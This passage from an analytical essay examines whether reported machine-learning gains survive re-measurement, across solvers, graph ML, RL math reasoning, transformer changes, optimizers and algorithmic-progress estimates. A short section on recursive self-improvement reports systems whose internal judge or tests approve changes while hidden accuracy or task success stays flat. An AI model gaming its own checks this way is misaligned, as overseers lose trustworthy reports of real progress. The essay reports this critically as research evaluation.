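For a second test, McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers that used physics-informed neural networks on fluid equations. They had left these networks, which are widely known among researchers to be slower than standard solvers, out of their first test. Five of the 60 papers reported the networks' speed relative to a standard solver in the abstract, and seven reported it anywhere in the paper. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 reported relative speed in the abstract.

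This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the review included a paper among the 76 only if it reported speed. Among papers that report speed, 5 of the 7 on a slow method and 61 of the 76 mention it in the abstract, a small difference. The stronger evidence is that 53 of the 60 papers on a slow method don't report its speed. Selective reporting would explain that, although some of those researchers may have had aims other than speed. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but no proof.

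### Graph data

Graph machine learning deals with linked things, such as atoms in a molecule or papers that cite each other. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers, then looked for baselines with significantly lower scores than an earlier paper had published for the same method on the same dataset. Of the papers that allowed this comparison, 67.1% contained at least one such baseline.

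Only 16.8% of the individual results were too low in this sense, but a paper usually contains many results. If each result independently had a 16.8% chance of being too low, a paper with six results would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.832⁶) of containing at least one that was. So the 67.1% figure doesn't mean that 67.1% of the papers reached a wrong conclusion.

The method also tends to overcount low baselines. It compares each score with the best one reported, which is partly luck when there are many reports. It counts any difference as significant if neither paper gave a margin of error. Papers may also use the same name for somewhat different methods. Extraction errors are a smaller worry. In a hand check of ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, though the program missed about a third of the results it should have found.

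In 38.5% of the cases, using the better published score would have closed at least half the gap between the baseline and the best result on that dataset. For example, the paper that introduced Peptides-struct, a dataset of small proteins, reported a low score for a simple network. Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues later found that the same kind of network, properly tuned, was among the best, and that the low scores had exaggerated the advantage of newer transformer-based designs. Low scores were less common on a group of benchmarks whose maintainers keep a public ranking, where the best score for a baseline is easy to look up.

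Ritzert also compared the published methods with a plain neural network that ignores the links. In 57.3% of the papers, every other method's score on a small dataset called Cornell was lower than the best published score for the plain network. A higher score on Cornell is therefore weak evidence that a method makes better use of links, which is the field's goal.

### Mathematical reasoning in language models

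In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested small language models that various groups had trained further to solve mathematics problems. They ran the released models on six benchmarks with the same software and hardware, chose the best answer-generating settings for each model, and averaged three or ten runs. One benchmark, the 2024 edition of the American contest AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

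The results depended on the model that each group started from. Seven of the models were made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill 1.5B, which DeepSeek had already trained on worked solutions, to make it more accurate. Only one, DeepScaleR, improved robustly, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. Three others, the OpenRS models, had reported strong gains on several benchmarks, but none of those gains were reproduced when the models were tested again.

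Reinforcement learning produced larger gains in models without that earlier training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, three methods raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. The version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions still scored higher, at 82.9%. A fourth method, Open Reasoner Zero, started from a related model and beat Alibaba's instruction-trained version of that model on five of the six benchmarks.

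Gains from training on worked solutions held up best. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. The solutions came from a larger model, so this shows that a small model can learn to reason from a better one, but not how to produce the better one.

Hochlehnert and colleagues may have been too harsh on some of the weaker gains. They list a model called STILL-3 among those with no significant improvement, but it averaged 34.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for R1-Distill. Single runs vary by about 5 points, but each of these figures averages ten runs, so the standard error of the 6-point difference due to variation between runs is only about 2.3. The gain on those 30 problems is therefore probably real. A gain on contest problems in general is less certain, because the choice of problems adds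 an error that more runs can't reduce, and the difference on the 2025 problems was only 1.7 points.

Without running any models, Chandak and colleagues found that most of seven popular papers had reported scores that were too low for their starting models. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The paper reported a starting score of about 49%, but Hochlehnert's group measured 64.3% for the same model. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards is about 6 points and the gain from rewards for correct answers is about 14.

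This subtraction combines two different test set-ups. If the better set-up would have raised the trained model's score by 15 points too, the original gains would stand. The three methods that Hochlehnert's group tested on the same starting model gained 12 to 15 points when the starting and trained models were scored the same way. This suggests that, at least for correct rewards, about half of a 29-point gain is real.

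*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a rerun of the random-reward experiment. Random rewards again raised the Qwen model's score and did little or nothing for Llama, a model from Meta. But the Qwen model had started low because the test put each question in Qwen's official chat format, which the model handled badly. Training largely restored the score it got without that format.

The Spurious Rewards team responded to the criticism by testing more prompts, and reported that its results held across them. It also found that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards had. That supports the critics' main point, since changing the prompt teaches the model nothing. By February 2026, the abstract of its paper included a warning that such gains don't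 reflect genuine improvements in capability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question of why random rewards help at all as still open, and sets out several competing explanations. One is that the model had memorised the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reports that training on a single problem raised a smaller Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. According to the published abstract, all but 8.6 of those 37.6 points came from correcting the format of the answers.

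*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of the gain from training comes from answer format. Scoring programs often check only for an answer inside a typeset box. A model that writes "the correct answer is B" without a box may therefore get no credit, and training can raise its score just by teaching it to use the box. Lyu tested four models of about seven billion parameters, each before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored by a program that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the gain, or 77% when language models read the answers instead.

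These percentages don't apply to reinforcement learning in general. Lyu chose the prompts and decided which scoring program to use on each benchmark, so the gains aren't those in the original papers. The 82% leaves out comparisons without a clear gain, and including them lowers it to 75%. In a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. The same was true of the smaller models on mathematics itself, where they already boxed nearly all their answers before training.

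### When the ranking held

The best-known evidence that reported progress does survive comes from image recognition. By the late 2010s, researchers had been testing their programs on the same ImageNet pictures for years, and many suspected that scores were rising because researchers had gradually fitted their methods to those pictures. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, and tested existing programs on both new sets without any retraining.

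Accuracy on the new pictures was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, but the programs' ranking hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet pictures and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 pictures. If the field had merely fitted its methods to the old pictures, the newest programs should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably slightly harder, and that years of reusing the same test had done little damage.

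This result is compatible with the discouraging ones because the studies tested different things. Recht's group tested finished programs, which differed in design, size and training all at once. Their study shows that the later programs really were better at recognising pictures, but it can't show which new idea caused the improvement, or whether an older design would have done as well with the same effort. Musgrave's group held everything but the method fixed and found that the method mattered little. A field can therefore make large gains even if most of its papers are wrong about where the gains come from. Recht's group also tested programs that spanned years of large improvements, so the stable ranking they found doesn't mean that a new test would confirm a lead of half a point.

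### How re-measurements can mislead

Comparing methods again takes months, and researchers mostly do it where they already suspect a problem. McGreivy and Hakim chose the equations they knew best, in a field where they had seen weak baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues began with earlier warnings about their own and neighbouring fields. One was a 2009 study of document search, in which Armstrong and colleagues found that the reported improvements "don't add up". Fields with careful baselines are rechecked less often, so the failure rates in these studies probably overstate the rate elsewhere.

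Publication bias can affect re-measurements too. A group that reran twenty methods and found the published ranking about right would have no surprising result to publish. The published studies have titles that include "reality check", "worrying analysis" and "sober look". Since nobody registers such projects in advance, nobody knows how many confirmed the gains but were never published. The work on ImageNet shows that a partly reassuring result can become well known, but that work also found a large drop in accuracy.

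People who didn't invent a method may also run it badly. In the metric learning study, FastAP came at or near the bottom on all three datasets with training batches of 32 images. When Musgrave's group repeated the test on the bird dataset with batches of 256, FastAP did about as well as the other methods. A method that needs unusual conditions will do badly in any study that tests every method under the same standard conditions, but this may not matter to its users, who can supply the conditions it needs. Ferrari Dacrema's group couldn't rerun the methods from 11 of the 18 papers it examined, and nobody knows whether those would have done better or worse than the other seven.

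Critics can also make the opposite mistake and tune the baseline harder than the new method. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched for the best settings of every simple method on every dataset, but mostly ran the neural networks with the settings from the original papers. They argued that this was fair because the original papers had reported those settings as the best for the same data, and they planned to tune the networks again in later work. Each network also had to beat several simple methods at once, and the best of several scores benefits from chance. Some of the gaps were small. On a dataset of Pinterest pictures, one network put the hidden item in its top five 68.7% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the best simple method. A gap that small shows that the network had no clear advantage, but not that it was worse.

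These biases don't explain the largest reversals. Slightly unequal tuning can't turn a solver that is 24 times faster into one that is 10 times slower, and a baseline that recommends the most popular items has no settings to tune. The biases matter most when a conclusion depends on a difference of a point or two.

### What share of the gains holds up

The studies counted different things:

| Study | What they checked | What held up |
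|---|---|---|
| Musgrave and colleagues | 12 newer loss functions and related methods | 7 beat the 2006 baseline on two of three datasets, none on the third |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 7 neural recommenders | 1 consistently beat the simple methods |
| McGreivy and Hakim | 76 claims of faster or better solvers | 14 used a fair baseline |
| McGreivy and Hakim | 10 of those claims, rerun | 3 kept a smaller advantage |
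| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 7 models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B for accuracy | 1 improved robustly |
| Lyu | An average gain of 22.5 points outside mathematics | 4.0 points |

The studies by Ritzert and by Chandak's group don't measure what share of reported progress survives a new comparison, because a baseline score that is too low shows only that a gain is doubtful.

An estimate for a whole subfield is most feasible for the fluid equations, because McGreivy and Hakim tried to include every paper in their review. All ten rerun papers were among the 60 with weak baselines, and seven lost to a better solver. If the ten were a random sample of the 60, about 42 would lose, and 34 of the 76 papers in the review (45%) would keep some advantage. With only ten reruns, the 95% interval for that share is about 26% to 72%. The ten also weren't a random sample, since McGreivy and Hakim favoured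 famous papers on simple problems, for which standard solvers may be especially good.

The answer also depends on whether one counts successful papers or measures their gains. The most cited solver paper counts as a success because its method was still faster after the rerun, but the speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7. Most of the newer loss functions in metric learning also count as successes on two datasets, although a claimed doubling of performance shrank to a few points.

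In these studies, most of the reported improvement usually disappeared, though a minority of methods kept a clear advantage. The studies can't be combined into a figure for machine learning as a whole, because none of them drew its papers from the whole field and an average would depend mainly on which subjects had attracted critics. Results also vary widely within a single subject. In reinforcement learning, for example, format explained most of the gain in four small models but almost none in a larger one. These studies give reason to doubt a particular gain, but finding out whether it is real requires rerunning that method.

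## How can the field advance when so many published improvements fail?

AI systems became far more capable between 2019 and 2026, even as researchers found that many published gains disappeared when they compared methods again. Both can be true because every later system can use a method that works, while a method that fails takes up some of its inventors' time and computing and is then forgotten. More computing power and better training data also improve systems without any new method, though researchers disagree about how much each of these has contributed.

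### Changes to the transformer

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, in 2017. By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to it, but the most widely used systems had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of the changes in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained nearly all the variants with the same settings, and in most cases held either the number of parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) or the amount of computation roughly constant. They compared the variants on their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and on language tasks such as translation.

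Most of the changes made no meaningful difference or made the model worse. The baseline reached a loss of 1.838, where lower is better, while the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, reached 1.863. Some of the changes that helped were minor, such as SwiGLU, a different formula inside each layer, which lowered the loss to 1.789 without slowing training. Others added parameters or took longer to run. Several of the helpful changes had come from people working in the same codebase, which suggests that a gain can depend on unreported details of the code. The lowest loss, 1.758, came from the Switch Transformer, which was developed in that codebase and is a "mixture of experts", a network with many more parameters that uses only some of them for each word.

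To check their code, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 of the techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct. The shared settings are a bigger concern. When they tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, its early loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful change shouldn't need much tuning, which is a reasonable expectation for someone who wants to add it to an existing system.

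Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer changes on larger models, with a baseline that now included SwiGLU (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline). At 1.2 billion parameters, six changes scored above the baseline by more than the usual noise, six scored below it by more than the noise, and seven were within the noise. Only two of the six gains survived a correction for running 19 tests. One was from HybridNorm, which repeatedly failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other was from Softpick, which raised average accuracy on 12 language tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. Even Softpick's gain is uncertain, because a direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 when multiplied by 19 to apply the same correction.

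### Optimizers that claimed to beat AdamW

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have claimed that a new one trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW.

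They measured speed by the amount of training text each optimizer needed. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

where L is the loss, D is the amount of text, and α, B and β are constants. If a new optimizer reached a certain loss, they used the curve to find how much text AdamW would have needed to get there. The speed-up is that amount divided by the amount the new optimizer used.

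"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" tuned every optimizer before comparing them, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. This tuning alone explained many of the claimed speedups over AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Correcting just the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast.

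| Comparison | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|
| Claimed in most of the original papers | 1.4–2× |
| Best result after equal tuning, 0.1 billion parameters | 1.4× |
| Best optimizers, about 0.5 billion parameters | about 1.3× |
| Best optimizers, 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1× |

At the largest size, the lower loss no longer led to better answers. Models trained with Muon, one of the strongest new optimizers, averaged 66.98% on ten language tests, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But the Chinese company Moonshot trained its far larger Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. That isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the extrapolation. Rankings also depended on training conditions. Semenov and colleagues rated Muon lower in a study from about the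 same time, and Wen's group attributes the difference largely to the smaller batches of text in those experiments.

A speed-up of 1.1× still saves about 9% of the training text, which is worth having when training is expensive. Ten independent gains of that size would together give a speed-up of about 2.6×. A field could therefore advance through small improvements, provided they are real and can be combined.

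### Estimating progress from what computation doesn't explain

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less computation because methods or data improved. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers estimate it as a remainder. In the simplest model,

C = A × T,

where C is a system's capability, T is the computation that went into training it, and A is efficiency. Dividing C by T gives A. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, economists estimate technological progress in the same way, as the growth in output that more labour and capital can't explain. The weakness is also the same. Anything that improves capability without adding computation ends up in A, whether it is a clever method or a cleaner set of web pages.

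The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction, and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. At the slowest rate in that range, ten years of progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of only 44. Whitfill later argued that the estimate was about ten times too high overall, because models trained with more computation also tended to be more efficient. The researchers told MIT's computer science laboratory that their approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

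Estimates for more recent years can be much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the annual gain at 16 to 60 times for 2023–2025, counting the training that follows a model's initial training on text. One critic replied that the estimate rests mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both are widely believed to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison.

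### A few large changes or better data

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind Ho's estimate, which they put at a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They retrained a small transformer with various improvements removed and found that most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they should have made the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the older long short-term memory network, or LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

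Their explanation is that some changes help more at larger scale. They define the gain from a new method as a function f(C), such that the new method needs only C/f(C) of computation to match the old method trained with C. For most of the changes they tested, f seemed to be constant, but it grew with C for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolate that it was about 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017's models and 352 times at the scale of 2023's.

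The other change whose value grew with scale was in how developers divided their computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla after one of their models. Gundlach's group estimated that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023, and everything else they counted a factor of 2.6. The product of the three unrounded factors is about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

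log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%.

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. A factor of about 6.5 between their total and Ho's remains unexplained.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because it comes from models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still accounted for most of the total even if the measured difference in scaling was off by 25%. But they acknowledge that few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. If so, the largest single gain in their account is partly due to a weak baseline.

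In an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and his co-authors also fitted versions of their model in which the benefit of scale improved over time, and they judged the effect negligible. Their data came from published models that differed in many ways at once, while Gundlach's came from controlled experiments on tiny models, so neither settles what happened at full scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that gains have depended on scale, but suggests that researchers may have found scale-dependent methods because they were building ever larger models, and might have looked for different ones if their budgets had been fixed.

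If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies largely avoid this problem by comparing new methods with ones only a few months old.

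Gundlach's group ran no experiments on data, which others think accounts for most of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired model designs from between 2019 and 2025 with datasets from different years. The 2019 dataset held only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by programs trained to predict which pages would improve a model. For training runs of 10¹⁹ calculations, newer data increased efficiency 12-fold and newer model designs increased it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

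These findings conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the change that Gundlach's group found most important. Both studies found fairly small gains from later changes to the model. Together, the results are consistent with the transformer bringing a large gain around 2017 and better data doing more than better designs after that. Beren Millidge objects to the term "algorithmic progress" for this reason in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls it a bit of a misnomer.

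*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, compares three similar estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress. Ho's halving time is 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses that the improvement is 4 times a year, which means a halving time of 6 months. Gundlach's group estimates 3 times a year in another paper, which means about 7½ months. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the first estimate concerns the computation used in training, the second is a guess, and the third is based on the prices that companies charge for running models.

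Byrnes also puts some changes in a separate category because he doesn't think they can be measured as efficiency. A reader of his post disagreed about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, arguing that a small model with this extra training can match a larger one without it. A measure based on loss can miss much of this improvement. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after their initial training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

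### Why a cheaper score is not the same as a better method

The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). It estimated that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, correctly answering 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

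This is the cost of running a model, whereas Ho's estimate concerns the cost of training one. It also depends on prices, which reflect competition and cheaper chips as well as better methods. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025), the paper by Gundlach's group behind Byrnes's third estimate, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The group then looked only at open models, which carry little premium because any company can offer them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left the estimate of about 3-fold a year for better algorithms.

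A benchmark score can become cheaper to reach without tasks becoming cheaper to complete. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year over 2025–2026, but that the cost of a completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and the amount of text they produced grew faster than its price fell. A stable ranking of models also doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of the rate of progress. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking barely changed, but the estimated annual rate changed by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6.

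### What a count of papers leaves out

A field can advance even when most of its published improvements fail, because a single success can be large. Suppose that a hundred papers each claim to make training 10% more efficient, and 99 of the methods fail when someone tests them again. If the hundredth paper introduced the transformer, the gain was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, by Gundlach's estimate. A reader who believed all the papers would greatly overestimate the gain at 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000-fold. Concluding from the 99 failures that the field had stood still would also be a large error, since it would miss the transformer's contribution.

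Even careful comparisons can miss a real improvement if they use small models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased as models grew, while Muon's advantage shrank. A change that looks useless at a billion parameters might help at a hundred times that size, and few academic groups can afford to check. Mixtures of experts did well in Narang's tests in 2021 and later became one of the main ideas behind DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale.

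Papers about new methods also provide little information about how much computation companies are adding. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Such spending can make systems much better even in a year when every new method fails.

Much of the engineering never appears in papers. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. The LessWrong forum user gw suggests this may be because OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with training larger models and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If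 so, outsiders counting papers during those two years would have missed the work as it happened.

The changes that later researchers build into their baselines are a better guide to progress than the number of papers. SwiGLU was one of more than 40 changes that Narang's group tested in 2021, and by 2026 it was part of the standard baseline. However, this evidence takes years to appear and leaves out whatever companies don't disclose.

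## Which signs in the papers show that a problem is no nearer to solution?

Scores don't establish whether anyone has come closer to solving a problem. A reader who can't rerun a field's methods can still look for evidence by comparing what its papers attempted in different years, though this takes longer than reading the latest results table.

### A reading procedure

The first step is to write down the problem, and what a solution would do, before looking at any results. "Continual learning", for example, is too vague, but a solution could be defined as a language model that works in an office for a month, learns the firm's procedures from that work, still knows them a year later, and has lost none of its earlier skills. A reader who sets the standard after seeing the results can always find one that the field has met or one that it hasn't, just as researchers can choose their datasets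 after seeing the scores.

The reader then collects papers from several years, spending about the same effort on each year. A good way to find them is to look up everything that cites an early, well-known paper on the problem, because anyone who later claims a solution will probably cite it. The reader shouldn't start from a critic's list of failures, since that will mostly turn up failures.

Before comparing scores, the reader notes what each paper's system had to do, how large the problem was, what help the system got and what counted as success. Suppose methods scored 60% at remembering five facts in 2018 and 60% at remembering five thousand in 2026. The scores are flat, but the field has advanced a long way. If scores had instead risen from 60% to 95% on the same five facts, the field would have got better at a small task without showing that it could remember five thousand.

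Seven signs in such a record suggest that a problem is no nearer to solution. All of them can also have innocent causes.

### What the papers attempt

Researchers often begin with toy tasks, which are small artificial problems that isolate one difficulty. A common one in continual learning shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits, using a new fixed order for each task, and checks whether a network that has learned the latest order can still read digits in the earlier ones. Researchers who succeed at a toy task normally move on to something harder. If the same toy task is still the hardest one in papers eight years apart, the methods have probably failed on anything larger. It has to be the hardest because researchers also keep old tasks that run quickly and allow comparison with earlier work, usually alongside harder ones.

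Researchers can also narrow the goal without saying so, as when "reading comprehension" came to mean predicting the answers in particular datasets. Readers can notice this by comparing an early definition of the problem with what later papers measure under the same name. Narrowing can be good science, because solving part of a problem is often the best way to start, but it is more worrying if nobody returns to the rest.

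Introductions are weaker evidence. If a paper from 2026 describes the problem as open in the same terms as a paper from 2018, its authors presumably know of no solution. But they also have to justify writing another paper, so they have a reason to play down what others have achieved. This incentive is the opposite of the one that inflates results tables. It therefore helps to check what the introduction cites. A claim that "current models cannot do this" is weak evidence if it rests on a test from 2019, and much stronger if the authors tested a current system and it failed.

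Old baselines that remain competitive are better evidence, because they are compared directly with newer methods. The contrastive loss of 2006 and the simple recommendation methods in earlier sections are examples. But an old baseline can remain competitive even when the field has progressed. The benchmark may be almost solved, which leaves a better method little room to score higher. The baseline may also have improved, since a 2017 design trained on better data with better settings is much stronger than it was in 2017. The problem may then be much nearer to solution, even though the progress did not come from a new method.

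### What happens to a method afterwards

The inventors of a promising method know it best and have the most to gain from making it work on a larger problem. If they publish a small demonstration and never a larger one, they may have tried and failed. They may also have graduated, joined a company, run out of money for computing, or moved on to something else, as some of the social scientists in Franco's study did. If they keep working on the same problem but switch to a different method, that is stronger evidence of failure, because it rules out most of these other explanations. How much a missing follow-up should count depends on how likely they would have been to publish one if the method had worked, which a later section discusses.

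A similar sign is that later systems don't use a published method. A method that solved an important problem should be adopted, as SwiGLU was in language models. If it isn't, perhaps it didn't work outside the original paper.

Memory networks show how this inference can go wrong. These neural networks, which search a separate store of information when they answer a question, were popular for a few years and then faded, along with related designs such as neural Turing machines. Eric Chu, who had interned with Jason Weston, one of their inventors, offers a possible reason in *Too early for continual learning*: the benchmarks of the time didn't require memory. If a network can pass a test without a memory, adding one can't help much, however well it works, so the method's disappearance would reflect a fault in the tests.

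Chu thought continual learning was in a similar position. Researchers had proposed several methods, such as elastic weight consolidation, which protects the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. But Chu found the tests for these methods contrived, and expected the subject to return once there were capable agents that needed to keep learning. Chu presented this as an opinion and didn't test it. A reader could check it by seeing whether the old methods perform well on any later benchmarks that do require memory.

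An idea can also stay in use under another name. Some memory networks search their memory by taking a weighted average of its entries. Attention in transformers does something very similar with the words of its input. Someone who searched recent papers for "memory network" would miss this.

### The comparison that is missing

Sometimes nearly every paper leaves out the one experiment that would show whether a claim is true. A recent example is research on recursive self-improvement, which aims to build AI systems that get better at improving themselves. The ambitious claim is that such a system's "improver", the procedure that proposes changes, itself gets better over time.

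Suppose a coding system solves 40% of its test problems at first and 55% after five rounds of changing itself. The final system is better, but this doesn't show that the improver, the part that makes the changes, has got better too. The original improver might have achieved the same gain in five rounds. Researchers can run it unchanged for five rounds as a control, which shows whether letting the improver change helped overall. But by the fifth round the two improvers are working on different systems, and one system may be easier to improve. To settle whether the improver got better, researchers can give the first and fifth improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the systems they produce.

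Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies in full, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six studies claimed to have produced a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets. Only 22% of the 90 studies ran the whole process more than once and checked the results of each run.

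A self-improving system can pass its own tests without getting better. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which a model's internal judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while the model's accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

The count shows that most of these claims are untested, but the missing comparison doesn't show that the improvers failed to get better. The related comparisons usually favoured the new procedure, and the decisive one takes a lot of resources because it means running the process again from a common starting point. A missing comparison is more suspicious if it would take few resources and has been missing for years, or if experts already expect a bad result, as with the unreported speeds of physics-informed neural networks.

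Several signs found together may have the same cause, in which case they count as only one piece of evidence. For example, a poor benchmark can keep researchers on the same toy task, let an old baseline score as well as newer methods, and give nobody a reason to adopt a better method.

### A worked example: learning from as little text as a child

Sample efficiency is a good problem to try this on. Language models need far more text than people do. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard, according to the organisers of BabyLM. In this yearly competition, which began in 2023, entrants try to train good models on about as much language as a child hears or reads.

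The standard track of the BabyLM Challenge allows 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, and the organisers rounded this up to 100 million. A smaller track allows 10 million words, about as much as a child hears in the first two to five years. Solving the full problem would require a model that learned as much from 100 million words as a 12-year-old has learned, including grammar, general knowledge and the ability to pick up new tasks.

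BabyLM is also less affected by publication bias than most of the literature. The organisers publish the scores of unsuccessful entries too, and in 2023 they gave an award for a compelling negative result. For 2026 they planned to reject competition papers only for serious faults, such as unjustified claims or too little detail to repeat the work.

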